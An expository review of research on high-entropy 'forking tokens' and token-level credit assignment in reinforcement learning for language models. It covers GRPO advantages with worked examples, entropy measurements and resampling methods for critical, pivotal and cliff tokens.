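# High-entropy forking tokens as decision points in language-model reinforcement learning

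## Training a language model on the final answer, and the problem of crediting single tokens

Forking tokens are the places in a language model's written answer where several next words are all fairly likely. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) named them and reported that the fifth of tokens where the model was most uncertain accounted for nearly all the improvement from reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward instead of by example. The finding belongs to a line of research, most of it since late 2024, on which tokens deserve credit for a correct answer. This is hard to determine because a model in training may write ten thousand tokens on a mathematics problem, and the only feedback is whether the final answer was right. Nearly all the evidence comes from openly available models of 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, working on mathematics.

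### From a prefix to a reward

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *MA-RLHF* (Chai, Sun and colleagues, 2024) gives the average length of a token in OpenAI's ChatGPT as three quarters of a word. The model's input is the prefix, which is the question plus every token written so far. Its output is a probability for each token in the vocabulary as the next one. After "the square root of 49 is", nearly all the probability may be on "7". After "to solve this, we", it spreads over "can", "need", "first" and many others. Token entropy is the usual measure of this spread. A sampler draws one token according to the probabilities and appends it to the prefix, and the cycle repeats until the answer ends. A rollout is one complete answer produced this way, or one sampled continuation of a partial answer. Because the draws are random, eight rollouts for one question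 usually give eight different texts, and often more than one final answer.

*VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) describes this in reinforcement learning terms. The prefix is the state, the next token is the action, and the model is the policy, which assigns a probability to each action in each state. Appending a token to a prefix has only one possible result, so all the randomness comes from the policy. The reward is zero until the last token.

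A very simple program can compute the reward. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the term reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) for training in which a checking function returns a fixed positive reward if the answer is verifiably correct and 0 otherwise. This function replaces the reward model used in the older method of reinforcement learning from human feedback, where a second network trained on human preferences scores the answers. Checkers work best on answers with a rigid format, so *DAPO* (2025), an open training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, uses mathematics questions rewritten to have integer answers. For example, if the original answer was a fraction containing a square root, the new question asks for the sum of the integers in it. Because the checker compares only the final answer, faulty reasoning that reaches the right integer still receives the full reward.

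### Turning a reward into an update

Training changes the model's parameters so that the average reward over many rollouts goes up. Sutton, McAllester and colleagues (1999), in *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, proposed doing this directly, by moving the parameters of the policy along the gradient of expected reward. For a language model the gradient takes this form:

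$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} A(s_t, a_t)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\right]$$

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, J for the expected reward, T for the number of tokens in the answer, s_t for the prefix at position t, and a_t for the token sampled there. The term with the logarithm is the direction in which to move the parameters to make that token more likely after that prefix. The factor A is the advantage, which is how much better this token is expected to do than the average choice at the same point. A positive advantage pushes the token's probability up, a negative one pushes it down, and the size of the advantage scales the push. The total update sums these pushes over all positions and averages the sums over rollouts.

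Training compares the reward with an average, instead of using the reward directly, because subtracting a good baseline makes the gradient much less noisy. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu, 2026) gives the standard argument for why this is valid. The probabilities of all possible next tokens sum to 1, so a push whose strength does not depend on which token was sampled averages to zero. Subtracting any baseline that depends only on the prefix therefore leaves the expected gradient unchanged.

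The advantage isn't known in advance, so proximal policy optimization (PPO), for years the default algorithm, estimates it with a separate value network that predicts the expected reward at every prefix. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) lists the drawbacks for language models: the value network is usually about as large as the policy, and it has to be accurate at every token although usually only the last one gets a score. Kazemnejad and colleagues tested such networks on mathematical reasoning and found that they barely beat a random baseline at ranking alternative next steps.

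### GRPO on a group of eight answers

*DeepSeekMath* introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which replaces the value network by sampling a group of answers to one question and scoring each answer against the rest of the group. DeepSeekMath's training run used 64 answers per question, and DAPO's used 16.

Suppose that three of the eight are correct. The rewards are 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, and their mean is 3/8 = 0.375. Each correct answer lies 0.625 above the mean and each wrong one 0.375 below it. The squared deviations sum to 3 × 0.391 + 5 × 0.141 = 1.875. Dividing by 8 gives a variance of 0.234, and the square root gives a standard deviation of 0.484. (Dividing by the group size follows the formula in *Klear-Reasoner* (2025); dividing by 7 would give 0.518 and slightly smaller advantages.) The advantage is the deviation over the standard deviation:

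- for a correct answer, 0.625 / 0.484 = +1.29
- for a wrong answer, −0.375 / 0.484 = −0.77

The three advantages of 1.29 and the five of −0.77 cancel because deviations from a mean always sum to zero. With rewards of +1 and −1, which DAPO uses, the mean becomes −0.25 and the standard deviation doubles to 0.968, but the two advantages stay the same.

GRPO then assigns each answer's advantage to every token in that answer. Each token in a correct 4,000-token answer gets +1.29, while each token in a wrong 6,000-token answer gets −0.77, even if it is part of a correct algebra step. The size of the push still varies from token to token because the logarithm term in the gradient varies.

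Clipping and a penalty limit the update. Clipping removes any gain from moving a token's probability further once it has changed by more than a set fraction, commonly 20 per cent, from its value at sampling time. The penalty discourages drift from a reference model. GRPO also averages over the tokens within each answer before averaging over answers, so a token in a long answer weighs less than one in a short answer.

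The division by the standard deviation has a side effect, which the table shows for other groups of eight.

| Correct answers out of 8 | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage, correct | Advantage, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 3 | 0.375 | 0.484 | +1.29 | −0.77 |
| 4 | 0.500 | 0.500 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.331 | +0.38 | −2.65 |

The only correct answer in a group gets twice the push that each correct answer would get if there were three. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this as a bias towards questions on which nearly all the answers agree. Mishra and colleagues analyse GRPO without the division by the standard deviation, and so reach a seemingly opposite conclusion, that the learning signal fades as a question becomes too easy or too hard. Without the division, the advantages in the worked group would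 be 0.625 and −0.375. With or without it, a group that is entirely right or entirely wrong contributes nothing, because every reward equals the group's mean.

DAPO, the baseline in Wang and colleagues' experiments, modifies GRPO. It drops the drift penalty and raises the upper clipping limit from 0.2 to 0.28 so that improbable tokens can gain probability faster. It also filters out questions whose sampled answers are all correct or all wrong, gives every token in the batch equal weight, and increases the penalty for overlong answers gradually with their length. It keeps GRPO's advantage, which is a single number for each answer.

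### One bit for ten thousand tokens

Credit assignment, the problem of working out which earlier choices caused a later reward, is an old problem in reinforcement learning, and long answers make it severe. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 69 papers on the subject since January 2024, gives typical answer lengths of about 500 tokens for grade-school problems and 10,000 to more than 30,000 for hard competition mathematics. The reward for a 10,000-token answer is one bit of information, right or wrong.

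Mishra and colleagues prove that if the only reward comes at the end, and later rewards count as much as earlier ones, GRPO assigns the same advantage to every position in a rollout. The advantage is the total reward still to come minus a baseline. The total is the same at every position because all the intermediate rewards are zero, and the baseline is the same because GRPO computes it once, from the group. The advantage therefore helps distinguish good rollouts from bad ones, but gives no information about which tokens within a rollout were good. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) notes that in theorem proving, the choice of lemma may matter far more than tokens that are there for the sake of grammar, yet GRPO weights them all alike. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside*, similarly distinguish a few pivotal decisions from many routine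 continuations.

Mishra and colleagues call this a credit assignment failure, which slightly overstates the problem. The baseline argument above still holds, so apart from the rescaling by the standard deviation, the update points in the right direction on average. But uniform credit makes the update noisier. Suppose all eight answers in the worked group begin with "Let" and have equal length. That word receives three pushes of +1.29 and five of −0.77, which cancel exactly, as they should, because the word made no difference. Now suppose only six begin with "Let", the three correct ones and three of the wrong ones. The pushes add up to about +1.55, so training makes "Let" more likely as an opening, although the split may be pure chance. Such accidents average out over enough questions and samples, but with ten thousand tokens per answer there are a great many of them, and generating samples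 takes a lot of compute. Zhang considers uniform credit a crude approximation that nonetheless works for shorter answers.

Assigning exact credit to a token requires the success probability at a prefix, which is the chance that the model reaches the correct final answer when it continues from that partial answer. One can estimate it by sampling a number of continuations from the prefix and computing the fraction that end correctly. The success probability depends on both the prefix and the model, so a stronger model would have a higher one from the same partial solution. With a reward of 1 or 0, the success probability equals the expected reward, and a token's advantage is the success probability just after it minus the success probability just before it.

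Along a correct answer, the success probability starts at its value for the bare question, which is 0.375 if the worked group is representative, and ends at 1. The exact advantages of the tokens are the changes in this probability, so they must sum to 0.625 however long the answer is. Before dividing by the standard deviation, GRPO gives 0.625 to every token. In a correct answer of 10,000 tokens, that adds up to 10,000 times the exact total, and the excess has to average out.

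The exact credit may also be spread very unevenly. Kazemnejad and colleagues estimated the probability of success between the steps of answers to competition problems from the MATH dataset, and found that most steps changed the estimate little or not at all. In one of their examples, a single step supplies the key insight, and every sampled continuation after it reaches the correct answer.

### The length of the problem

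The horizon of a task is the number of choices between its start and its reward. *Action abstractions for amortized sampling* (2024) calls this the task's depth and lists it as one of the properties that make credit assignment hard, along with scarce rewards and the number of possible routes to a reward. *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (2026) makes the stronger claim that the number of samples the standard approach needs grows exponentially with the horizon.

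A toy case shows how the number of attempts needed could grow exponentially with the horizon. If a task consists of two-way choices that must all be right, and the policy picks at random, ten choices succeed once in 1,024 attempts and twenty about once in a million. Until an attempt succeeds, every answer in a group gets the same reward, so GRPO has nothing to learn from. A model that already gets three answers in eight right doesn't have this problem. For such a model, a long horizon mainly adds noise to the credit. In both cases, the length of the horizon depends on what one counts. If one counts tokens, a 10,000-token answer has a horizon of 10,000.

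But if only a few of those tokens are real choices, the problem may be much shorter than it looks. This idea relies on temporal abstraction, which treats a run of small actions as one larger action (a macro action or, in the older literature, an option). Chai and colleagues apply it to language models, reasoning that merging tokens into macro actions leaves fewer decision points and a shorter path from each decision to the reward. Applied to forking tokens, each fork would start a new macro action and the tokens up to the next fork would carry it out, so the horizon would be the number of forks.

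## Where a model is uncertain: token entropy in written reasoning

Counting forks requires a rule for finding them, and most of this research uses token entropy. Entropy takes little compute, unlike the success probability, because the model already calculates the token probabilities to generate text.

### The formula and two cases

Wang and colleagues define the token entropy at position t as

$$H_t = -\sum_{j=1}^{V} p_{t,j}\,\log p_{t,j}$$

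where V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary and p_{t,j} is the probability that the model gives to token j as the next one. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat.

Suppose one token has probability 0.99 and another has probability 0.01. The likely token contributes 0.99 × 0.01005 = 0.010 and the unlikely one 0.01 × 4.605 = 0.046, so the entropy is 0.056 nats. If instead five tokens have probability 0.2 each, each contributes 0.2 × 1.609, and the entropy is 1.609 nats. Raising e to the entropy gives the number of equally likely tokens that would have the same entropy, which is 1.06 in the first case and 5 in the second.

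Entropy is a property of a position in the text, not of the word sampled there. A model may choose "since" from many plausible words in one sentence and be nearly certain of it in another. Entropy also depends on the model, so two models reading the same text will be uncertain in different places.

### A census of a million tokens

Wang and colleagues had Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, answer the 2024 and 2025 problems of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a school competition with whole-number answers. They computed the entropy at each of the more than one million tokens they collected. It was below 0.01 for 50.64 per cent of the tokens, which in a choice between two tokens means that the likelier one has a probability of at least about 0.999. The 20 per cent with an entropy above 0.672 are the forking tokens.

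That threshold, 0.672, is lower than the word "fork" may suggest. A choice between two tokens at 60 and 40 per cent has an entropy of 0.673. A position where one token has 90 per cent and 32 others share the rest equally has almost the same entropy, though the model writes the same token there nine times in ten. The researchers set the threshold at a percentile they chose, and there is no gap in the data at that point. Nearly 30 per cent of tokens have entropies between 0.01 and 0.672. Because the threshold selects the top 20 per cent of tokens, an average answer of 10,000 tokens has about 2,000 forking tokens.

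Wang and colleagues averaged the entropy of each token that occurred more than 100 times, then examined the hundred tokens with the highest averages and the hundred with the lowest. The highest included words that connect steps of reasoning, such as "wait", "however", "thus", "since" and "because", and words that open a mathematical argument, such as "suppose", "assume" and "define". The lowest were mostly word endings, fragments of source code and pieces of formulas. Most other tokens mix the roles of these two groups. Most of the uncertain positions were already uncertain before reinforcement learning. In Qwen3-14B, 86.67 per cent of the positions in the top fifth by entropy were the same before and after it.

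Later work finds much the same words among the most and least uncertain tokens. *HTPO* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2026) repeated the measurement with the same model, using 16 answers to each of 500 questions from a different mathematics set, and connectives again had the highest average entropy. He and colleagues report the same split. *MetaphorStar* (2026), which trains a model to interpret metaphors in images, extends the pattern beyond mathematics, but its uncertain tokens also include "the", "is" and pronouns, which are harder to see as turning points. *Mitigating Overthinking in Large Reasoning Language Models via Reasoning Path Deviation Monitoring* (2026) found that the least uncertain 60 per cent of tokens add almost nothing to an answer's total entropy, and that the most uncertain are mainly transition words. But its chart of those words shows only complete English words, so digits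 and pieces of formulas could not appear.

Connectives are over-represented among uncertain tokens, but most uncertain tokens are something else. *Where Reasoning Breaks* (2026) counted logical connectives in answers to ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles. They made up 4.05 per cent of the tokens from a Gemma model and 6.73 per cent from a Phi model. Among the most uncertain 1 per cent of tokens, they were 5.77 times as common in Gemma and 2.01 times as common in Phi, which works out to about 23 and 14 per cent of those tokens. Papamichalis and Ruane (2026), in *What Does Chain-of-Thought Entropy Measure?*, looked at the most uncertain fifth of tokens, using a wider list of 71 connectives plus formatting tokens. In a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on reasoning written by the larger DeepSeek-R1, a third of those tokens were on the list.

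### Turning uncertainty up and down

The word lists show what the model writes where it is uncertain, but not whether the uncertainty is useful. Wang and colleagues tested this by changing the sampling temperature, which divides the model's raw scores before the sampler converts them to probabilities. A temperature below 1 concentrates probability on the most likely tokens, and one above 1 spreads it more evenly. They used one temperature where the entropy exceeded 0.672 and another everywhere else. They then varied one while holding the other at 1, and measured the average score on the two AIME exams.

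Lowering the temperature at the uncertain positions hurt the score much more than lowering it elsewhere. Raising it elsewhere could make the model write nonsense, while raising it at the uncertain positions gave much better results. A moderate increase there improved on the normal setting. Wang and colleagues conclude that these positions work as forks and benefit from high entropy.

Part of the contrast follows from arithmetic, though. If a token has probability 0.99 and there is one alternative, a temperature of 0.5 raises the token's probability to 0.9999, so cooling the confident positions changes hardly any draws and could hardly have affected the score. A temperature of 2 lowers it to 0.91, and the unlikely alternative is drawn about once in eleven times instead of once in a hundred. Over thousands of word endings and digits, that is enough to ruin an answer whether or not any of those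 positions is a fork. For a 60/40 choice, these temperatures give 69/31 and 55/45, and either choice still leads to a reasonable sentence.

Despite this objection, the finding holds that the model does better when it keeps some variety at its uncertain positions. But the experiment changed all of those positions together, about a fifth of the tokens in the answer. The result would look the same if every one of them mattered a little, or if one in a hundred mattered a lot and the rest didn't matter, so it gives no reason to call any particular uncertain token a fork.

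### Uncertainty about wording

A position can have high entropy because the model has several ways to say the same thing. If "So", "Thus", "Hence", "Then" and "Therefore" are equally likely and the same equation follows each one, the entropy is 1.609 nats, but the choice makes no difference to the answer. A 60/40 choice between writing "12" and "7" as the result of a sum has less than half that entropy, but it may determine whether the final answer is correct.

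Papamichalis and Ruane make this precise by dividing the vocabulary into their list of connectives and formatting tokens, which they call the scaffold, and everything else, which they call content. Entropy then splits exactly into three parts:

$$H = H_b(s) + s\,H^{S} + (1-s)\,H^{C}$$

Here s is the total probability of the scaffold tokens, and H_b(s) is the entropy of the choice between scaffold and content. H^S is the entropy of the next token given that it is a scaffold token, and H^C is the entropy given that it is a content token.

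Their example compares two positions. At the boundary between two thoughts, the model is equally likely to write a connective or continue without one, but the content that follows is nearly certain, with an entropy of 0.08. In the middle of a calculation, a connective is unlikely and the content entropy is 1.34. To finish the arithmetic, suppose that five connectives are equally likely in both places and that the total chance of a connective in mid-calculation is 2 per cent.

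| Position | Connective or not | Which connective | Which content | Total entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between two thoughts | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.04 | 1.54 |
| In mid-calculation | 0.10 | 0.03 | 1.31 | 1.44 |

Ranking by total entropy puts the boundary first, although the model is about sixteen times less uncertain there about the substance.

This happens often in real models. When the 1.5-billion-parameter model wrote its own answers to competition problems, 39 per cent of its average entropy came from whether to use a connective and which one. Ranking positions by content entropy instead of total entropy replaced about two fifths of the positions in the top fifth. The effect was larger in models trained on mathematics or on a stronger model's reasoning, where scaffold choices drove 26 to 41 per cent of the top fifth, against at most 3 per cent in the older GPT-2 and Pythia models. Papamichalis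 and Ruane tested no model above 3 billion parameters, and the split between scaffold and content entropy depends on which words are on the list of connectives.

*Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) identified the positions where two models' next-token probabilities differed most and sampled 20 short continuations from each model there. The continuations differed mainly in formatting, such as single or double dollar signs around a formula, or in minor wording. Disagreement between models isn't the same as one model's entropy, but a high value of either measure may reflect stylistic choices.

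The choice of connective may still matter, since writing "Wait" instead of "So" may send the model back to check a step. Papamichalis and Ruane found that the choice of connective carries 0.81 nats, a little over one bit, of information about the first content token after it, so connectives are not interchangeable. The result is weaker evidence that they decide answers, because some of the 0.81 nats may reflect grammar (different words naturally follow "because" and "however") and the next content word comes long before the final answer.

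### Uncertain for lack of knowledge, and certain where it counts

High entropy may also reflect a gap in the model's knowledge. *R2R* (2025), a system that uses a large model in place of a small one for selected tokens, examined 7.6 million tokens and found that the small model's entropy was on average 3.8 times as high where the two models diverged as where they didn't. Some of the positions where they diverged are presumably not forks for the larger model.

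A token can have low entropy and still be essential, as digits often are. *Demystifying Entropy-based Selection for Chain-of-Thought Compression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) tested whether entropy identifies the parts of a written solution that a model needs. It deleted most of the reasoning, keeping only the sentences with the highest or lowest average entropy, and had the model answer from what was left. Across six models and problems in mathematics, logic and science, neither choice reliably beat keeping sentences at random. On the 2025 AIME problems, keeping the high-entropy sentences was worse than random for all six models.

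Keeping individual low-entropy tokens worked on mathematics, mainly because they included the numbers. When the experimenters kept only the number tokens, with the internal activations computed for them in the full text, the models nearly recovered their original accuracy from 10 to 20 per cent of the reasoning. This is compatible with the idea of forks, since the text a model needs to reread may not be where it chose its path. But it shows that a low-entropy token can carry content that the answer depends on. He and colleagues also note that some low-entropy tokens in incorrect answers are confident errors.

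### What "wait" has to do with the right answer

Hwang, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *Oops, Wait*, compared connectives directly with correctness. They measured token probability, not entropy, and only for the first token after each paragraph break, where a new step tends to begin. Six open reasoning models answered 30 AIME problems, 100 other competition problems and 100 graduate-level science questions. The researchers averaged the probabilities within each answer, and then separately over the correct and the incorrect answers. The results for R1-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, included these:

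| First token of a paragraph | Average probability, correct answers | Average probability, incorrect answers |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 15.40% | 25.75% |
| Alternatively | 3.74% | 8.98% |
| But | 3.74% | 7.23% |
| Therefore | 4.14% | 1.60% |
| First | 2.50% | 0.82% |

The words associated with right and wrong answers barely changed between the 7-, 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions of the model, but they changed with the training recipe.

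The table doesn't show that second thoughts cause errors, because a hard question probably produces both more second thoughts and more wrong answers. If "wait" and similar words caused errors, blocking them should have raised accuracy. When Hwang and colleagues did so, average accuracy fell from 81.0 to 77.3 per cent in R1-32B and from 74.7 to 70.1 in QwQ-32B, another reasoning model. Blocking the words associated with correct answers lowered accuracy less, by 0.8 and 1.5 points. The results were different for s1.1-32B, a model trained on only about 1,000 worked examples, which did slightly better without the words associated with errors and nearly five points better without those associated with correct answers. The losses in the other two models were modest, perhaps because a model that can't write "wait" can reconsider in other words.

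The same word may also serve different purposes at different points in an answer. Hwang and colleagues cut the reasoning off at successive points, made the model answer immediately, and tracked the probability of its answer. In many solutions this probability rose in one sudden jump. A "wait" before the jump usually came with an attempt to reconsider, while a "wait" after it usually introduced a check of an answer already reached. The later "wait" can't have caused the jump, however uncertain the model was when it wrote the word. The pattern also varied by model, with a "wait" before the jump about four times as likely to be followed by a large rise in R1-32B as in s1.1-32B. Hwang and colleagues call their analyses correlational, and say that establishing what a "wait" does would require intervening on individual tokens.

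## Finding the tokens that change the outcome by resampling

Resampling estimates how much each token in an answer changes the probability of success. An experimenter cuts a finished answer after some token, samples new continuations from that point, and records the fraction that succeed. The experimenter then does the same one token later, and the difference between the two fractions estimates the effect of the added token. Repeating this at every position produces a curve of success probability along the whole answer.

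A token is consequential if choosing it changes the probability of success by a stated amount. Since November 2024, several research groups have looked for such tokens, calling them critical, pivotal or cliff tokens, and each group has used its own definition.

### What resampling costs and how precise it is

The number of tokens needed to resample at every position grows with the square of the answer's length, because each position needs its own continuations and each continuation runs to the end of an answer. *Cliff Tokens* (Ko, Lee and colleagues, 2026) puts the total at about NT²/2 tokens for N continuations at each of T positions. With 64 continuations per position, a 1,000-token answer requires 32 million tokens and a 10,000-token answer requires 3.2 billion.

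Even 64 continuations give only a rough estimate of the success probability p. The standard error is √(p(1 − p)/N), where N is the number of continuations, which comes to 0.0625 when p is 0.5 and N is 64. A token's measured effect is the difference between two such estimates, so its standard error is 0.088. If the success probability stayed at exactly 0.5 through a long stretch of text, a fall of 0.2 or more between neighbouring positions would still appear by chance about once in eighty positions. Halving the error takes four times as many continuations.

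There is also a limit on how much a token can matter, which follows from the model's own probabilities:

$$P_{t-1} = \sum_{w} \pi(w)\,P_t(w)$$

Here π(w) is the probability that the model writes token w next, and P_t(w) is the success probability after it does. The success probability before a token is therefore the average of the success probabilities after each possible token, weighted by how likely the model is to write it. For example, suppose the model writes one token with probability 0.6, which leaves a success probability of 0.2, and every alternative leaves 0.9. The success probability before the token is 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.48, so writing the likely token lowers it by 0.28. A token with probability 0.99 has 99% of the weight in this average, so writing it can't change the success probability by more than 0.01, and any larger measured change is an error.

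### Critical tokens: the point where hope runs out

*Critical Tokens Matter* (Lin, Liang and colleagues, 2024) applied resampling to wrong answers. It sampled 64 continuations after each token and defined the critical token as the first one after which no continuation is correct, provided that fewer than 5 per cent are correct after every later token. In its leading example, a word problem, the model wrote "owed" and no continuation from there reached the right answer. Making the model choose another word, such as "paid", greatly improved its chances.

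The researchers examined 200 wrong answers written by the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 base model, 100 to problems from the MATH training set and 100 to problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. They found a critical token in all of the MATH answers and 99 of the GSM8K answers, and took this as proof that critical tokens exist. But the definition almost guarantees this result. A wrong answer always ends with a success probability of zero, so the probability must reach zero for good at some point, and the token at that point counts as critical whether the probability fell in one jump or declined slowly.

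Their replacement test is better evidence. They banned the critical token, had the model choose a different one at the same position, and let it continue. About 30 per cent of single attempts were then correct, and with 64 attempts per answer, the model got at least one right for more than 90 per cent of the answers. They set the success rate with the critical token left in place to zero by definition. Zero correct out of 64 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 4.6 per cent, but that is still far below 30 per cent. In many of these answers, therefore, changing one token gave a prefix that the model could still complete correctly.

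However, the critical token may not have caused a large fall in the success probability. If the model would have written that token nine times in ten, and banning it gives a success rate of 0.3, then the success probability before the token was only about 0.03. The answer was already very likely to fail, and the ban raised its chance of success by forcing the model to write something it rarely would have.

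The critical token often came before or after the token that human annotators marked as the point where the answer went wrong. Of the 100 critical tokens in the GSM8K answers, 33 came before the mistake and 32 after it. Of the 100 in the MATH answers, 56 came before it and 31 after it. When the critical token came after the mistake, the model could still have corrected its error for a while. Numbers and mathematical operators made up 45 of the critical tokens in the GSM8K answers and 56 in the MATH answers. Function words, which include most connectives, made up 18 and 23.

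Lin and colleagues wanted to train on critical tokens, but resampling a whole training set would have taken too much compute. They instead trained two more models, one on correct answers and one on incorrect ones, and treated a token as probably critical if it was unlikely under the first and likely under the second. On GSM8K this took as little as 0.002 per cent of the compute that resampling would have taken. But the score compares the probabilities that the two models give a token, and doesn't measure the success probability.

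### Forking paths: which answer, not whether it is right

In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) used the term "forking token" before Wang and colleagues did, but defined it differently. They call a token forking if replacing it with another likely token leads to a very different outcome, regardless of how uncertain the model is at that position. They also track which final answer the model gives, not whether it is correct, so a fork may lead from one wrong answer to another.

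They started from a single answer by OpenAI's GPT-3.5. At every position they took each alternative token with a probability of at least 5 per cent, up to ten of them, and sampled 30 continuations from each. A second model extracted the final answer from each continuation. They then weighted these answers by the probabilities of the tokens that led to them, which gave the distribution of final answers at that position. This took about a million tokens, or two dollars, for each starting answer, so they limited the study to 30 questions from each of seven tasks.

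They then looked for forks with two statistical methods. With change-point detection, they looked for sudden breaks along the text in the distance between the current distribution of answers and the one at the start. They counted a break if the data favoured at least one break over none by a factor of more than nine. For survival analysis, they took the tokens that the model could have written instead at each position, and added up the probabilities of those that would have shifted the distribution by a distance above 0.6 (a shift from 50/50 to 85/15 is about 0.5). From these sums they computed the chance of reaching the end of the answer without drawing any such token.

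| Task | Answers with a break | Average chance of drawing no forking alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking a flipped coin | 0% | 0.20 |
| Joining the last letters of names | 63% | 0.30 |
| Mathematics, multiple choice (AQuA) | 30% | 0.33 |
| Grade-school mathematics (GSM8K) | 27% | 0.18 |
| Exam questions in many subjects (MMLU) | 43% | 0.13 |
| Multi-step general knowledge (HotpotQA) | 32% | 0.26 |
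| Story writing | 7% | 0.27 |

The two methods don't agree on which answers contain forks, because one counts jumps that happened and the other estimates the risk of jumps that could have happened. On the coin task, GPT-3.5's answer was usually settled from the beginning, so there were no breaks, yet the average survival chance, meaning the chance of avoiding every forking alternative, was only 0.20. A 5 per cent risk at each of 31 positions is enough to produce a chance that low. Across all the answers, Bigelow and colleagues found no correlation between the number of breaks and the survival chance.

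Some forks are easy to understand. When asked to identify an American actress born on 19 June 1972, the model was at first most likely to answer correctly with Robin Tunney. At the 34th token it wrote "Mia", the first name of Mia Sara, an actress born on 19 June 1967, and from then on nearly every continuation ended with her name. Other forks are less intuitive. In a grade-school problem whose correct answer was 21, the model's most likely final answer changed depending on whether it opened a parenthesis or wrote "by". The probability of a break at a position had almost no relation to the probability of the token there, and many of the most likely breaks came at highly probable tokens.

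Bigelow and colleagues found that 10 to 20 continuations per alternative gave nearly the same number of breaks as 30, which would halve the computation. In 2026, Bigelow and a different group of co-authors returned to the problem of reducing computation in *Forking Fast*.

### Pivotal tokens and pairs of single tokens

Microsoft researchers used resampling to produce training data for Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model. In *Phi-4 Technical Report*, Abdin, Eldan and colleagues (2024) define a pivotal token as one that sharply raises or lowers the probability of success. Their example is an answer by OpenAI's GPT-4o to a MATH problem on which its initial probability of success was 0.31. They sampled 529 continuations after each token and marked every change of 0.2 or more. The word "negative", to which the model had given a probability of only 0.31, changed the answer from a probable failure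 to a probable success. A few tokens later, "(a", which had a probability of 0.12, put the answer at risk of failure again. With this many continuations, the standard error of a difference is at most 0.031, so chance would almost never produce a change of 0.2.

Sampling that many continuations at every position would be too expensive for a large dataset, so Abdin and colleagues search for pivotal tokens by dividing the answer into smaller and smaller pieces:

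1. Estimate the success probability at the beginning and the end of a stretch of text.
2. If the two differ by less than a chosen gap, discard the stretch.
3. If they differ by more and the stretch is longer than one token, split it and treat each part in the same way.
4. If the stretch is a single token, keep it as pivotal.

Suppose the success probability jumps once in an answer of 1,024 tokens and is flat everywhere else. A search that halves the interval at each step finds the jump after ten splits, using 12 estimates of that probability, while a scan of every position needs more than a thousand. The search also makes far fewer comparisons, so it has fewer chances of a false alarm.

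The search can miss pivotal tokens. If the success probability rises from 0.3 to 0.8 and falls back to 0.3 within one stretch, the search discards the stretch, including both jumps, because the probabilities at its two ends match. Abdin and colleagues state that the method finds every pivotal token only if the success probability moves in nearly one direction. Their own example doesn't meet this condition, because the probability rises at "negative" and falls at "(a".

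Abdin and colleagues used the pivotal tokens for direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses by raising the probability of the preferred one relative to the rejected one. When the preferred response is a whole answer, training can also raise the probability of tokens that just happened to be in it. Using the GPT-4o answer this way would have strongly raised the probability of the risky "(a". They therefore made each pair from two single tokens that follow the same prefix, one that raises the success probability and one that lowers it. They used only questions that the model answered correctly between 20 and 80 per cent of the time, because pivotal tokens are rare on very easy and very hard questions. This produced about 247,000 pairs from mathematics, programming and multiple-choice questions.

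The rejected token is often not an error. In one example, the model can either multiply both sides of an equation by each denominator in turn or cross-multiply directly. Both methods are valid, but this model makes fewer mistakes when it cross-multiplies. Whether a token is pivotal therefore depends on the model's abilities as well as the mathematics, and another model might do better with the rejected token.

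Phi-4's training also included a round of ordinary DPO on whole answers, which GPT-4o had judged for accuracy, style and detail. Abdin and colleagues tested each round with and without the other:

| Training after supervised fine-tuning | Graduate-level science (GPQA) | Competition mathematics (MATH) | Programming (HumanEval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.3 | 77.1 | 79.5 |
| Pivotal-token pairs only | 53.6 | 80.5 | 81.6 |
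| Whole-answer pairs only | 52.4 | 77.6 | 81.5 |
| Both | 56.1 | 80.4 | 82.6 |

The pivotal pairs account for nearly all of the gain on MATH. But the two rounds used different questions, and the pivotal pairs came from checking answers against known solutions, while most of the whole-answer pairs came from a judge model. Some of the gain may therefore come from the reliable checking and not from the choice of tokens. A fairer test of single-token training would compare it with whole-answer pairs made from the same questions and checked in the same way.

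### Cliff tokens and a threshold for noise

Later work built on both the critical and the pivotal token. Some of it moved to coarser units, resampling whole sentences or steps of reasoning, which costs much less. Ko and colleagues stayed with single tokens, but had two objections to the earlier definitions. A critical token marks the point where the success probability has already reached zero, and so may come after the token that did the damage. A fixed cut-off such as 0.2 makes no allowance for sampling error. They define a cliff token as one where the estimated success probability falls by an amount Δ that satisfies

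$$\Delta_t > 0.1 + 1.645\,\sqrt{\frac{\hat p_{t-1}(1-\hat p_{t-1})}{N} + \frac{\hat p_t(1-\hat p_t)}{N}}$$

where the two p̂ are the estimates before and after the token, and N is 64. The square root is the standard error of the difference. Multiplying it by 1.645 gives the margin of a one-sided z-test at the 95 per cent level, which chance alone exceeds about one time in twenty. With the extra 0.1, the threshold ranges from 0.18 to 0.24, depending on the two estimates.

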